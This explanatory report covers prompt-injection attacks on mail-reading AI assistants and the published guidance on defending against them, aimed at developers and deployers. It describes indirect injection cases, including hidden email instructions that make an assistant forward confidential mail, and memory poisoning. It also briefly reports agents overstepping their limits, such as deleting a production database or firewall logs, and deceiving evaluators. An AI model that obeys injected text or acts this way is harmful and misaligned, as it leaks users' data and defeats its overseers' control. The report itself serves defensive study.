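# Security principles for AI agents and the responsibility of developers who deploy tool-using assistants

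## How tool-using assistants work and how they are attacked

A tool-using assistant is a program, built around a language model, that can act for a person as well as answer questions. It might search a mailbox, open a contract, book a meeting or send a reply. Many writers call such a program an "AI agent". The term has no settled meaning, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. US federal agencies write "SI agent" instead, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires them to say "super intelligence" in place of "AI".

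Assistants raise a security problem that ordinary software mostly avoids. A conventional mail program processes a message only in the ways its programmers coded, but an assistant's next action depends on the text its model receives, including text written by strangers.

Consider a hypothetical firm of 40 people. Each employee has a mailbox of 50,000 messages, two million in all, and the staff share 200,000 files, many about clients. The firm's own technical staff have connected a rented model to the mail and file systems. This assistant reads mail, searches files and sends replies.

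### From a request to a sent email

On its own, the model can only take in text and produce text. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions that its output calls for, and keeps track of the steps. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls this software "scaffolding" and describes an agent as at least one model plus the scaffolding that equips it with tools. Tools are functions that the harness can call, such as "search mail" or "send message". Memory is text that the harness saves from one task and supplies again in a later one. Permissions are stored outside the model and the harness, in the services that the tools reach. For example, the mail service records what the assistant's credential allows, usually as a set of named scopes, such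 as one for reading mail and another for sending it.

Suppose an employee types, "Tell Ms Okafor when her lease is up for renewal." The harness builds a prompt from the firm's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any notes from memory, and the employee's sentence. The model returns structured text that names the mail search tool and gives "Okafor" as the search term. The harness attaches the credential and passes the request to the mail service, which checks that the credential's scope allows reading and returns some messages. The harness adds those messages to the prompt and runs the model again. This time the model calls the file search tool, which finds the lease. On the third round, the model produces a call to the send tool with a recipient, subject and body. If the firm has set the harness to ask for approval, it stops and shows the employee the draft. Otherwise, it makes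 the call, the mail service checks that the scope allows sending, and the email goes out under the employee's name.

In that sequence, the mail service checks the credential but not who decided to send the email. From the second round on, the prompt also contains Ms Okafor's own messages, which nobody at the firm wrote, in the same run of text as the employee's request.

Different parties supply the different parts, and each controls only some of them.

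| Role | What it does | At the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and supplies the model | The AI company that rents out the model |
| Assistant developer | Connects the model to tools | The firm's technical staff |
| Deployer | Puts the assistant into service | The firm |
| Tool provider | Supplies a tool, connector or server that the assistant calls | The company behind the mail and file connectors |
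| User | Gives the assistant its tasks | Each of the 40 employees |

Sources use the word "developer" in two senses. In the Frontier Model Forum's list of who should do what, developers are the companies responsible for the underlying models, although a few lines earlier the same brief refers to developers who build "the agent or its underlying system". In May 2026, Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the "Five Eyes guidance"). It addresses "agentic AI developers", and a company can be one of those without ever having trained a model. A duty on "developers" might therefore fall on a large AI laboratory in one document and on a 40-person firm in another.

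### Instructions that arrive as data

Prompt injection is an attack in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the assistant as a user, and indirect when the text is inside something the assistant retrieves, such as an email, file, web page or tool result. The indirect kind is the bigger worry for the firm because the attacker doesn't need an account there, only somebody's email address.

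The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and its meaning has since drifted. Many people take it to mean tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls jailbreaking and treats as a different issue. A developer who thinks prompt injection means a model giving out a recipe for napalm will consider it the model provider's problem and keep connecting tools.

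The Frontier Model Forum describes an attack in which an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions directing the user's assistant to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. At the invented firm, this might start when an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The harness fetches the unread messages, including the stranger's, and puts them all in the prompt. The model then outputs a search for confidential correspondence, followed by a call to the send tool with an outside address. The harness carries out both because the credential allows both. Nobody has clicked a link or given away a password, and every component has worked as designed.

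*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this kind of attack "agent hijacking". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with a visible message for people and hidden instructions for AI assistants. These emails are evidence that criminals are trying the method, but they don't show how often it works. The field is still settling its terminology, and the draft taxonomy of attacks that NIST (2026) opened for comment on 9 November has a new index just for attacks on agentic systems.

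### Why the model cannot reliably tell the difference

SQL injection is an older attack of a similar kind. An attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes it into a command that the database then runs. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the user's input, so that the database cannot interpret the input as part of the command.

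The fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a parser can use SQL's grammar to separate code from data. English has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He argues that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token, or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that good practice can eliminate SQL injection.

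Harnesses label which parts of a prompt came from the system's owner, the user or a tool, and providers train models to give these sources different weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much these labels affect a model's internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they ran it on a real conversation, however, its scores depended on the style of the text, and the labels hardly affected them. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under their correct label, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words.

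The model's internal confusion about the source predicts its behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion and 70% of the time when it measured the most.

In the same experiments, plain injections, in which a web page hides a fake user command, worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Text that imitated a more trusted source raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. The models were OpenAI's from 2025, and newer ones may well do better on these particular attacks. But if Ye and colleagues are right that today's defences work by recognising familiar attacks, without reliably identifying where text came from, then a good score on known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

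*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in any architecture that maps instructions and data into one shared space without enforcing a separation between them. The proof does not rule out very low failure rates, or a future architecture that does enforce a separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists possible ways to enforce one, such as blocks of context that the model could read but not act on. It rates present methods (delimiters, role labels, written warnings to the model) as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary.

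Willison is scornful of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, and simple arithmetic supports his view. If each malicious email independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, however. Twenty copies of the same email may all fail, while an attacker who can test emails against the same product first may need to send only one.

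Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can do damage through the arguments of a tool call even when the model follows no outside instruction. For example, someone might email the firm a supplier's invoice that lists the wrong bank account but contains no commands. If an employee then asks the assistant to forward the payment details to a client, the assistant sends the client the wrong account number.

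### The confused deputy and least privilege

If the model cannot stop attacks, something outside it must, and computer security has ideas for this that are much older than language models. David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident roughly eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

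Tymshare had a compiler that kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records. The compiler's code had no way to specify that it was opening the billing file on the user's authority and the statistics file on its own.

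A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. In the example of the stranger's email, the assistant takes the compiler's place. It has the employee's authority over the mailbox, and the stranger supplies the forwarding address.

Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, but didn't have one. This works because a programmer can write the compiler to use the right token for each job. A model that picks its actions from a mixed stream of text can't be relied on to do this. According to David C, this is why designers could fix the classical confused deputy but can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less harmful. He advises them to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use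 every tool the assistant can call, and to consider not using a language model if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The usual way to limit the worst-case damage is least privilege, the sixth of eight design principles in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Two of the paper's other principles are closely related. Fail-safe defaults means that users and programs start with no access and someone must justify each grant. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access for authority.

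"Necessary to complete the job" is a clear standard only when someone can describe the job in advance. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline may want to stop him printing the whole list. The standard is easy to apply there because the agent's job is narrow and everyone knows its limits beforehand. It is harder to apply to the firm's assistant, because tomorrow's request could concern any of an employee's 50,000 messages and nobody can say today which one.

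### The lethal trifecta and the blast radius

Willison offers a quicker test for data theft. His "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An assistant that combines all three is open to the attack in the stranger's email. The firm's assistant combines them just by doing what any mail assistant does. A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, since anybody can write to it, so a single connector that can read and send mail provides all three.

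Removing an assistant's ability to send messages may not be enough to break the combination, because it can also leak stolen text by making a web request, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks by June 2025, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the flaw was named EchoLeak. He writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out rather than by making the model immune. Those fixes help customers of a finished product but do much less for a firm that has combined its own tools.

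The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft. An assistant with no way to send data out could still delete a client's files on a stranger's instructions. A wider measure is the blast radius, which is the most harm a compromised or mistaken assistant could do with the access it holds. The Frontier Model Forum compares two agents compromised by the same injection. The effect is small for the agent in a tight sandbox with narrow tool permissions, but the injection could lead to data theft or unauthorised system changes when the agent has broad access to the file system and stored credentials.

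The damage from a successful injection depends on how much access the firm gives the assistant. If the assistant runs with the access of the employee using it, an injection exposes 50,000 messages and whichever of the 200,000 files that employee can open, and any false email goes out under that employee's name. If the technical staff, to save trouble, give the assistant a single credential for every mailbox, the model is no easier to fool, but the same injection exposes two million messages, forty times as many, and can send mail as any of 40 people.

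### Harm without an attacker

Assistants can do damage without an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum describes agents that try to fulfil a benign request in a way the user did not intend. For example, an employee at the firm writes "send Martin the final accounts", but the firm has two clients called Martin, and the assistant sends one Martin's accounts to the other.

NIST, NSA and CISA call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Forwarding mail to the stranger was an instructed action, though the instruction came from the wrong person. Choosing the wrong Martin was uninstructed, because nobody told the assistant to do it. The agencies reserve the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, so a single misdirected attachment probably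 would not qualify.

The distinction matters when a firm chooses its defences. A filter for hostile text will find none in the employee's request. Limits on access help against both kinds of harm, and Saltzer and Schroeder justified least privilege mainly as a way to limit the damage from "an accident or error". The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart afterwards, because in either case the firm's mail log would show a message sent from an employee's account with a valid credential. To tell which had occurred, someone would need a record of the text that the model received before it made the call.

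## What the published guidelines ask of developers

Firms can find plenty of official advice on how carefully they must build their assistants, nearly all of it voluntary. Much of the detail is in the Five Eyes guidance, which six agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Programmers may be more likely to come across the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that has published lists of common software flaws for two decades. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency finished its own measures in June 2026. NIST, the US standards institute, keeps a catalogue of security controls that many organisations already follow, but it has not yet drafted the part that would cover agents.

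### Five classes of risk

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies divide the risks of agents into five classes and illustrate each with a short hypothetical story of something going wrong.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job requires. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and, for convenience, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews those permissions after launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions. The agencies' everyday examples of excessive permission are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The invented firm's assistant would match the email example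 if the technical staff gave it one credential for all 40 mailboxes.

Design and configuration risks depend on how developers put the parts together. A typical mistake is to check permissions only once, when the agent starts. In the example given, an attacker takes over the scheduling component of an agent that sorts support tickets. The agent goes on using its stored permissions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. At the firm, the same mistake could let an employee who lost access to a client's files on Monday still get them through the assistant on Tuesday. Checking permissions on every access, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, would prevent this.

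Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owner did not intend, with or without an attacker. An agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. In another of the agencies' examples, an insider asks a patching agent to install a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies also count deception as a behaviour risk. Some systems have given false information or behaved differently under evaluation, so tests before launch may not show how an agent will behave in use.

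Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components. Much of this class concerns systems in which one agent's made-up output becomes another's input. A firm with a single assistant can skip that part, but the warnings about tools still apply. A connector sends text back to the model, and that text can contain instructions. An attacker can also publish a malicious connector under a name similar to a real one. The agencies also say that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

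Accountability risks make it hard to find out afterwards what happened. The same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs, logs are long and repetitive, and some tools act outside the part of the system the organisation monitors.

The classes overlap a good deal. The agencies use the purchasing story as an example of a privilege risk, but it starts with a compromised tool (structural) and ends with misleading logs (accountability). An auditor can use the five classes as headings for a list of questions, but an incident may fit under more than one.

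### What the agencies recommend at each stage

The Five Eyes guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices for design, development, deployment and operation, and the agencies don't rank them. A 40-person firm can't adopt them all at once, so it has to work out which ones matter for one assistant built on a rented model.

At the design stage, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, so that other systems can tell it apart from the person it works for. The organisation should keep a register of approved agents, refuse any agent or key not on it, and limit each agent's permissions to its approved task. The workflow should include points where a person can watch, interrupt, approve or reverse what the agent does. The agencies also recommend security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, so that if one control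 fails, others still work.

The agencies tell developers to structure the prompt with a clear "instruction hierarchy", and they write that agents should consider how far to trust each source of data. The hierarchy is a weaker protection than it looks because it relies on source labels, which had little effect inside the models that Ye and colleagues tested. The firm should still use one, since it takes little effort, but can't treat it as a barrier. The agencies are cautious about input controls generally, and describe filtering and validation as a partial mitigation.

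The development stage mixes advice for two kinds of company. Some of it concerns training a model, such as exposing it to simulated attacks or using reward modelling (a learned score for the agent's behaviour) to catch it exploiting loopholes. The firm rents its model and can't do much of that. Other practices are well within its reach:

- try the assistant in a sandbox before connecting it to real mail
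- restrict it to an approved list of tools, in versions that someone has checked
- log every tool call in a form that people can read
- keep earlier versions, so that the firm can go back to one that worked

The agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. For larger systems, they suggest separating duties between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them.

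The agencies favour deploying an assistant gradually. The deployer starts it with little access and autonomy, expands both as evaluations justify it, and reduces them after a failure. By default, the agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. It should not be able to override hard limits, such as lists of forbidden actions. The agencies also want agents isolated, with no write access to logs, so that an attacker who takes over an assistant can't use it to erase the evidence. A written policy should state who owns the risk and who is legally accountable, though the agencies offer little more guidance on this question.

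Once the assistant is running, the deployer should monitor its inputs, outputs, tool calls, memory and any change in its privileges. Each request should get a fresh authorisation check, and high-impact actions should require credentials issued for that action. People, not the agent, should decide which actions require approval. The agencies' examples of serious errors include system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress" (data leaving the network). Read literally, network egress includes every email the firm's assistant sends to a client.

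The guidance has appeared in more than one form since May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued a web version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July and last modified it on 10 September. Developers who build their own harness can also consult a separate Australian document. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, that document explains how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk.

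### OWASP's ten risks and "least agency"

OWASP (2025) published its agentic Top 10 for 2026 on 9 December 2025, and its website still offered that edition in late November 2026. More than 100 practitioners and researchers worked on the list. Most of its entries describe a kind of attack or failure, so they are easier to turn into tests than the Five Eyes agencies' risks, which are sorted mainly by source.

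The table lists the ten entries. The real incidents come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario that launched the list. The hypothetical examples come from *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the project's leaders.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions replace the user's goal | EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
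| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | Hypothetical: a powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or component introduces harmful behaviour | An exploit of a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site |
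| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that an attacker supplied | AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False content in memory steers later tasks | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Attackers forge or alter agents' messages | Hypothetical: a fake agent joins under a copied description |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through linked agents | Hypothetical: a false alarm makes defence agents shut down a network |
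| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | Hypothetical: a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment that the agent called safe |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten entries on their list "are not theoretical risks". They name an incident for six of them but only assert that the other four have occurred, without giving a case, so the evidence is uneven.

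The firm can set some entries aside because its single assistant has no other agents to exchange messages with or pass errors to, and it doesn't run code. Memory poisoning deserves more attention than a small firm might give it. Sotiropoulos writes that in the Gemini attack, text planted in the assistant's long-term memory was still affecting its answers weeks later. If a stranger's email got a false note into the memory of the firm's assistant ("Ms Okafor's new address is..."), deleting the email would not remove the note. The Five Eyes agencies mention memory as a route for attack but don't give it a separate class.

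The main concept OWASP adds is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It limits what an assistant may decide and start on its own, while least privilege limits what it can access.

Suppose the firm builds two versions of its assistant, both with permission to read and send one employee's mail. One searches and drafts when the employee asks. The other checks the inbox every five minutes and answers whatever it finds. A review of their scopes would not distinguish them. But a stranger's email reaches the first version's model only if the employee's request brings it up, and the employee may notice a strange draft. The second version will read the email within five minutes and, at night, can act on it before anyone is awake.

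Least agency is harder to audit than least privilege. The mail service keeps a record of the scopes it has granted and enforces them whatever the model does. The limits on autonomy (which events start a task, how many steps it may run for, when it must stop) are usually set in the harness, so an auditor has to read the configuration and then check that the harness follows it.

EchoLeak shows why OWASP's contributors thought least privilege was not enough on its own. Sotiropoulos points out that Copilot leaked data using the victim's own permissions. The victim was entitled to read all of it, so an access rule written for people would not have stopped Copilot from reading it. He recommends "agent-aware" least privilege, along with content checks, monitoring and separation of duties. In practice, agent-aware least privilege means basing the assistant's access on what it needs for the current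 task, which is usually far less than what its user may see.

His list of dos and don'ts is more practical than the ten headings, but parts of it are too blunt to follow. For example, he tells developers not to trust instructions from users or other agents, but an assistant that took this literally couldn't act on any request. A workable rule would let the user's instructions start a task but not widen the assistant's permissions.

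### What Singapore and NIST have issued

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency released the final text of its addendum on agentic AI on 17 June 2026, after a public consultation in 2025. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the addendum supplements the agency's existing guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems, and that organisations should read it alongside them. It collects voluntary, practical measures for "system owners". This term helps a firm like the invented one, which might not be sure it counts as an "AI developer" but would know that it owns its system.

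NIST has several relevant projects, and the one that would matter most to the firm is among the least advanced. An overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, adjusted for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is the project page for a planned series. It lists five proposed uses:

- adapting and using generative models
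- using and fine-tuning predictive models
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- controls for developers

NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive models, which classify or forecast, in January 2026. It described the outline as a discussion draft, to be followed by an initial public draft. On 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the executive order on terminology, the page still listed both agent overlays only as proposed uses. NIST therefore had no overlay, even in outline, for an assistant that reads mail.

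Another NIST project, the Cyber AI Profile, is broader. Its preliminary draft, open for comment until 30 January 2026, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the security company AppOmni, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the draft had no guidance for complex systems such as agents that use other AI tools, though she thought it was great guidance for people without much expertise in AI security.

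The draft taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102; Hamin, 2026), is open for comment until 18 December 2026. It defines terms and describes attacks and mitigations so that later standards can use the same language. According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 edition already covered indirect prompt injection and the security of AI agents, and assessed the limits of each mitigation. Developers can use the taxonomy to check that a test plan covers every major type of attack, but it does not replace a list of controls.

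NIST, CISA and NSA have finished a set of ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Townsend (2026) reported on them in October in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

### How the requirements compare

The table compares the Five Eyes guidance with the mitigations Sotiropoulos gives for OWASP's ten risks. NIST has no agent controls to compare yet.

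| Requirement | Five Eyes agencies | Sotiropoulos, for OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The minimum access for the approved task, limited by resource, operation and time | Strict tool scopes, with no broad privileges or open-ended tools |
| Separate identity | Each agent has its own keys or certificates and an entry in a trusted register | Tokens tied to one workflow, with continuous authorisation |
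| Approval | A person approves high-impact actions before the agent takes them | Approval for each action |
| Isolation | High-risk agents in separate domains, with no write access to logs | Sandboxes for agents and outside tools, and isolated memory |
| Logging | Tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions and changes of privilege | Everything, with a record of where it came from |
| Testing | Sandbox trials, red teaming (simulated attacks) and continuous evaluation | Regular red teaming for injection, code execution, rogue behaviour and supply-chain tampering |

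The two columns differ most on approval. For the request about Ms Okafor's lease, requiring approval for each action would interrupt the employee three times over one email, twice for searches that were obviously part of the request. The agencies' version would interrupt once at most. It is less disruptive, but the firm has to decide which actions count as high-impact, and any it wrongly leaves out can go ahead without approval.

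The guidelines also differ on identity. A token tied to one workflow limits what a thief can do with it, but it doesn't necessarily show whether the assistant or the employee used it. The agencies' rule is meant to address that problem, and a firm could reasonably adopt both measures.

Following the advice on logging would give the firm a second store of confidential correspondence, because a complete log for its assistant would contain the text of every client email the model read. That store would need its own access limits and deletion date. Neither column addresses this problem. The Five Eyes agencies recognise that agents attract attackers by gathering sensitive data in one place, but their specific advice on the size of logs is to store them efficiently.

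The agreement between the columns is some evidence that these are the right requirements, but it would be stronger evidence if the groups had reached them independently. The agencies recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling. Apostol Vassilev of NIST sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list and co-wrote NIST's draft taxonomy. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also list reviewers from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Oracle, and report that Microsoft and Amazon now cite or embed OWASP's earlier work on agent threats. This fairly small community shares a view that may well be correct, but a mistake in one document could easily turn up in the others.

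### Who has to comply

None of these documents is legally binding on a private firm on its own. ASD's ACSC and its partners are making recommendations, even where they write "never" or "prohibit". In their disclaimer, they describe the material as general, warn readers not to treat it as legal advice, and decline liability for losses that result from relying on it. Singapore's measures are also voluntary, and OWASP is a foundation with no regulatory power.

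NIST's overlays could eventually matter more to US federal agencies, which have to draw the security controls for their own systems from SP 800-53. A finished overlay for agents would fit into that existing process. It would not impose the same duty on a 40-person company with private clients.

A voluntary document can become binding by contract. If a large client made the Five Eyes guidance a condition of doing business, the firm would owe that client whatever the contract specified. The firm would be wise to negotiate over individual practices before signing, because some of the hundred-odd recommendations are about training models, and it has no means of following those.

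### Is "low-risk tasks only" realistic?

In the introduction to the Five Eyes guidance, the agencies tell organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They add that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Of the published advice, this would change the most at the firm.

On a plain reading, an assistant that reads a whole inbox breaks this rule as soon as it is deployed. An employee's 50,000 messages will include contracts, bank details, complaints and probably a medical certificate. The same objection applies to a commercial product that searches all of a user's mail, even if the user only asks harmless questions.

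Other parts of the document are hard to reconcile with the plain reading. In the opening sentence, the agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". They later explain how to approve high-stakes actions (agreement among several agents, plus a person) and how to issue credentials for high-impact ones. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need for either. In the conclusion, the agencies advise "beginning with" low-risk tasks, and in the deployment section they describe expanding access in phases. The guidance as a whole makes more sense if low-risk work is the starting point and the restriction loosens as the evidence improves. However, the sentence in the introduction has no such qualification, and a firm would need good reasons of its own to use agents for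 more than low-risk tasks.

The best argument for the strict rule is that nobody knows how to stop prompt injection reliably. EchoLeak affected a product from Microsoft, which has far more security staff than the firm has employees. The agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", so a clean test result would not show that the assistant was safe with client files. Ms Okafor would also bear much of the harm if her correspondence leaked, though she had no say in whether the firm used an assistant.

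The first objection to the rule is that it focuses on tasks. Finding the renewal date of a lease is a low-risk task, but the assistant needs access to mail and files to do it, and an attacker can abuse all of that access, not just the part the task used. Summarising a confidential contract is a sensitive task, but an outsider has little to gain from hijacking a model that sees only that contract and cannot send anything out. The rule would allow the first arrangement, even though it is more dangerous, and forbid the second. The separate warning against broad access is better advice and corrects some of this problem.

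A strict rule may also leave very little for an assistant to do, since most business correspondence is confidential to some degree. The agencies might accept that result, because they suggest that organisations consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. But a ban has to be compared with what employees would do under it. Those who want an assistant may paste client emails into a personal account with another service, where the firm has no logs and no control over permissions.

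The agencies' caution seems right on present evidence for an assistant that reads a full mailbox and can send mail unprompted. It is less persuasive for narrower designs, and the guidance does not define "low-risk" in a way that settles the cases in between. Its advice on human approval does offer a usable method of classifying actions by their likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. The firm could apply that method to access as well as actions, and add OWASP's question about how much the assistant may do unasked.

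Suppose a firm first gave its assistant access to a shared mailbox for appointment requests, which holds 2,000 messages, and let it draft replies but not send them. The assistant would have no access to client files or personal mailboxes. A successful injection could still expose who was meeting whom, and could put a false time or a malicious link into a draft. The firm can describe that risk in a sentence and could probably repair most of the damage with a few phone calls. The same injection in an employee's own mailbox would reach 25 times as many messages, and nobody has listed the subjects they cover.

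## How responsibility is divided among the companies involved and the user

The invented firm can choose which mailboxes its assistant opens, but it rents the model and can't retrain it. The model provider can do that but has never seen the mailboxes, and a third company wrote the connector between the model and the mailboxes. A list of good practices is of little use until someone decides which company should follow each one. An industry body, several governments and a group of researchers have published schemes for assigning these practices, and the model providers have set out their own positions in their terms.

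### Duties that follow control

In its 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among five groups. Developers, the companies that train models, can anticipate how customers will probably deploy a model, assess its general risks, and help others downstream add safeguards. They also have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool use. The brief gives deployers a more concrete list: run the agent in a sandbox, apply least privilege, watch for anomalous behaviour, validate inputs and outputs, and keep audit logs where appropriate. Users choose what to use an agent for and how much access to give it.

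The Forum assigns no responsibilities to the other two groups. Tool and harness providers supply parts that developers and deployers integrate. Third parties are the merchants and websites that an agent deals with, which "may be able to" detect how much authority it has. The omission of tool providers is odd, because the Forum warns elsewhere in the brief that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and inject instructions, and that the AI developer may not know about a tool's weaknesses.

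The list reflects the Forum's view that guidance should fit each actor and the layers that actor directly controls. The layers are the model, the guardrails around it, the harness and the tools. At the invented firm, the technical staff built the harness, set the guardrails and picked the connectors, so most of the work falls to the firm. If it had subscribed to a finished assistant instead, the vendor would control the harness and take on much of that work, but the firm would still decide which mailboxes to connect.

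The premise is sensible as far as it goes, since there is little point in giving someone a duty they can't carry out. But the Forum is a body of model providers, and its scheme suits its members because it gives customers a list of controls while the members have "ongoing work". That is a reason to check the Forum's division against schemes from other people, though it doesn't make the division wrong. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who has no model to sell, also tells system designers to assume that the model will fail.

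### Three other schemes

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies divide their advice into four stages of work and name an audience for each. The design section is mainly for developers of agents, the development section for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation sections for vendors and operators. The firm's technical staff are the developers and the firm is the operator, so it needs all four sections.

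These labels don't separately identify the company that trains the model, tool providers or users, and the agencies don't define "vendor". The lack of a label for the company that trains the model is probably why their development section mixes advice on training with advice on choosing tools. The agencies tell operators to assign responsibility for errors clearly but let them decide who is responsible. In one of the agencies' scenarios, several agents jointly approve a payment, something goes wrong, and the fragmented logs make it hard to say which component or design choice caused the error. Assigning responsibility in advance would not help much there if nobody could show whose part had failed.

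Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) approaches the question from the deployer's side. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued it, while the Cyber Security Agency wrote the country's security addendum. The minister for digital development launched the framework at Davos in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it on 5 June. Compliance is voluntary, as the legal publisher Conventus Law notes, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

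IMDA says deployers remain accountable for their agents' decisions and actions, however many other companies are involved. The other parties it names are model developers, platform providers, system providers or app developers, tooling providers and end users. One company can fill several roles, as when a firm builds and deploys its own assistant.

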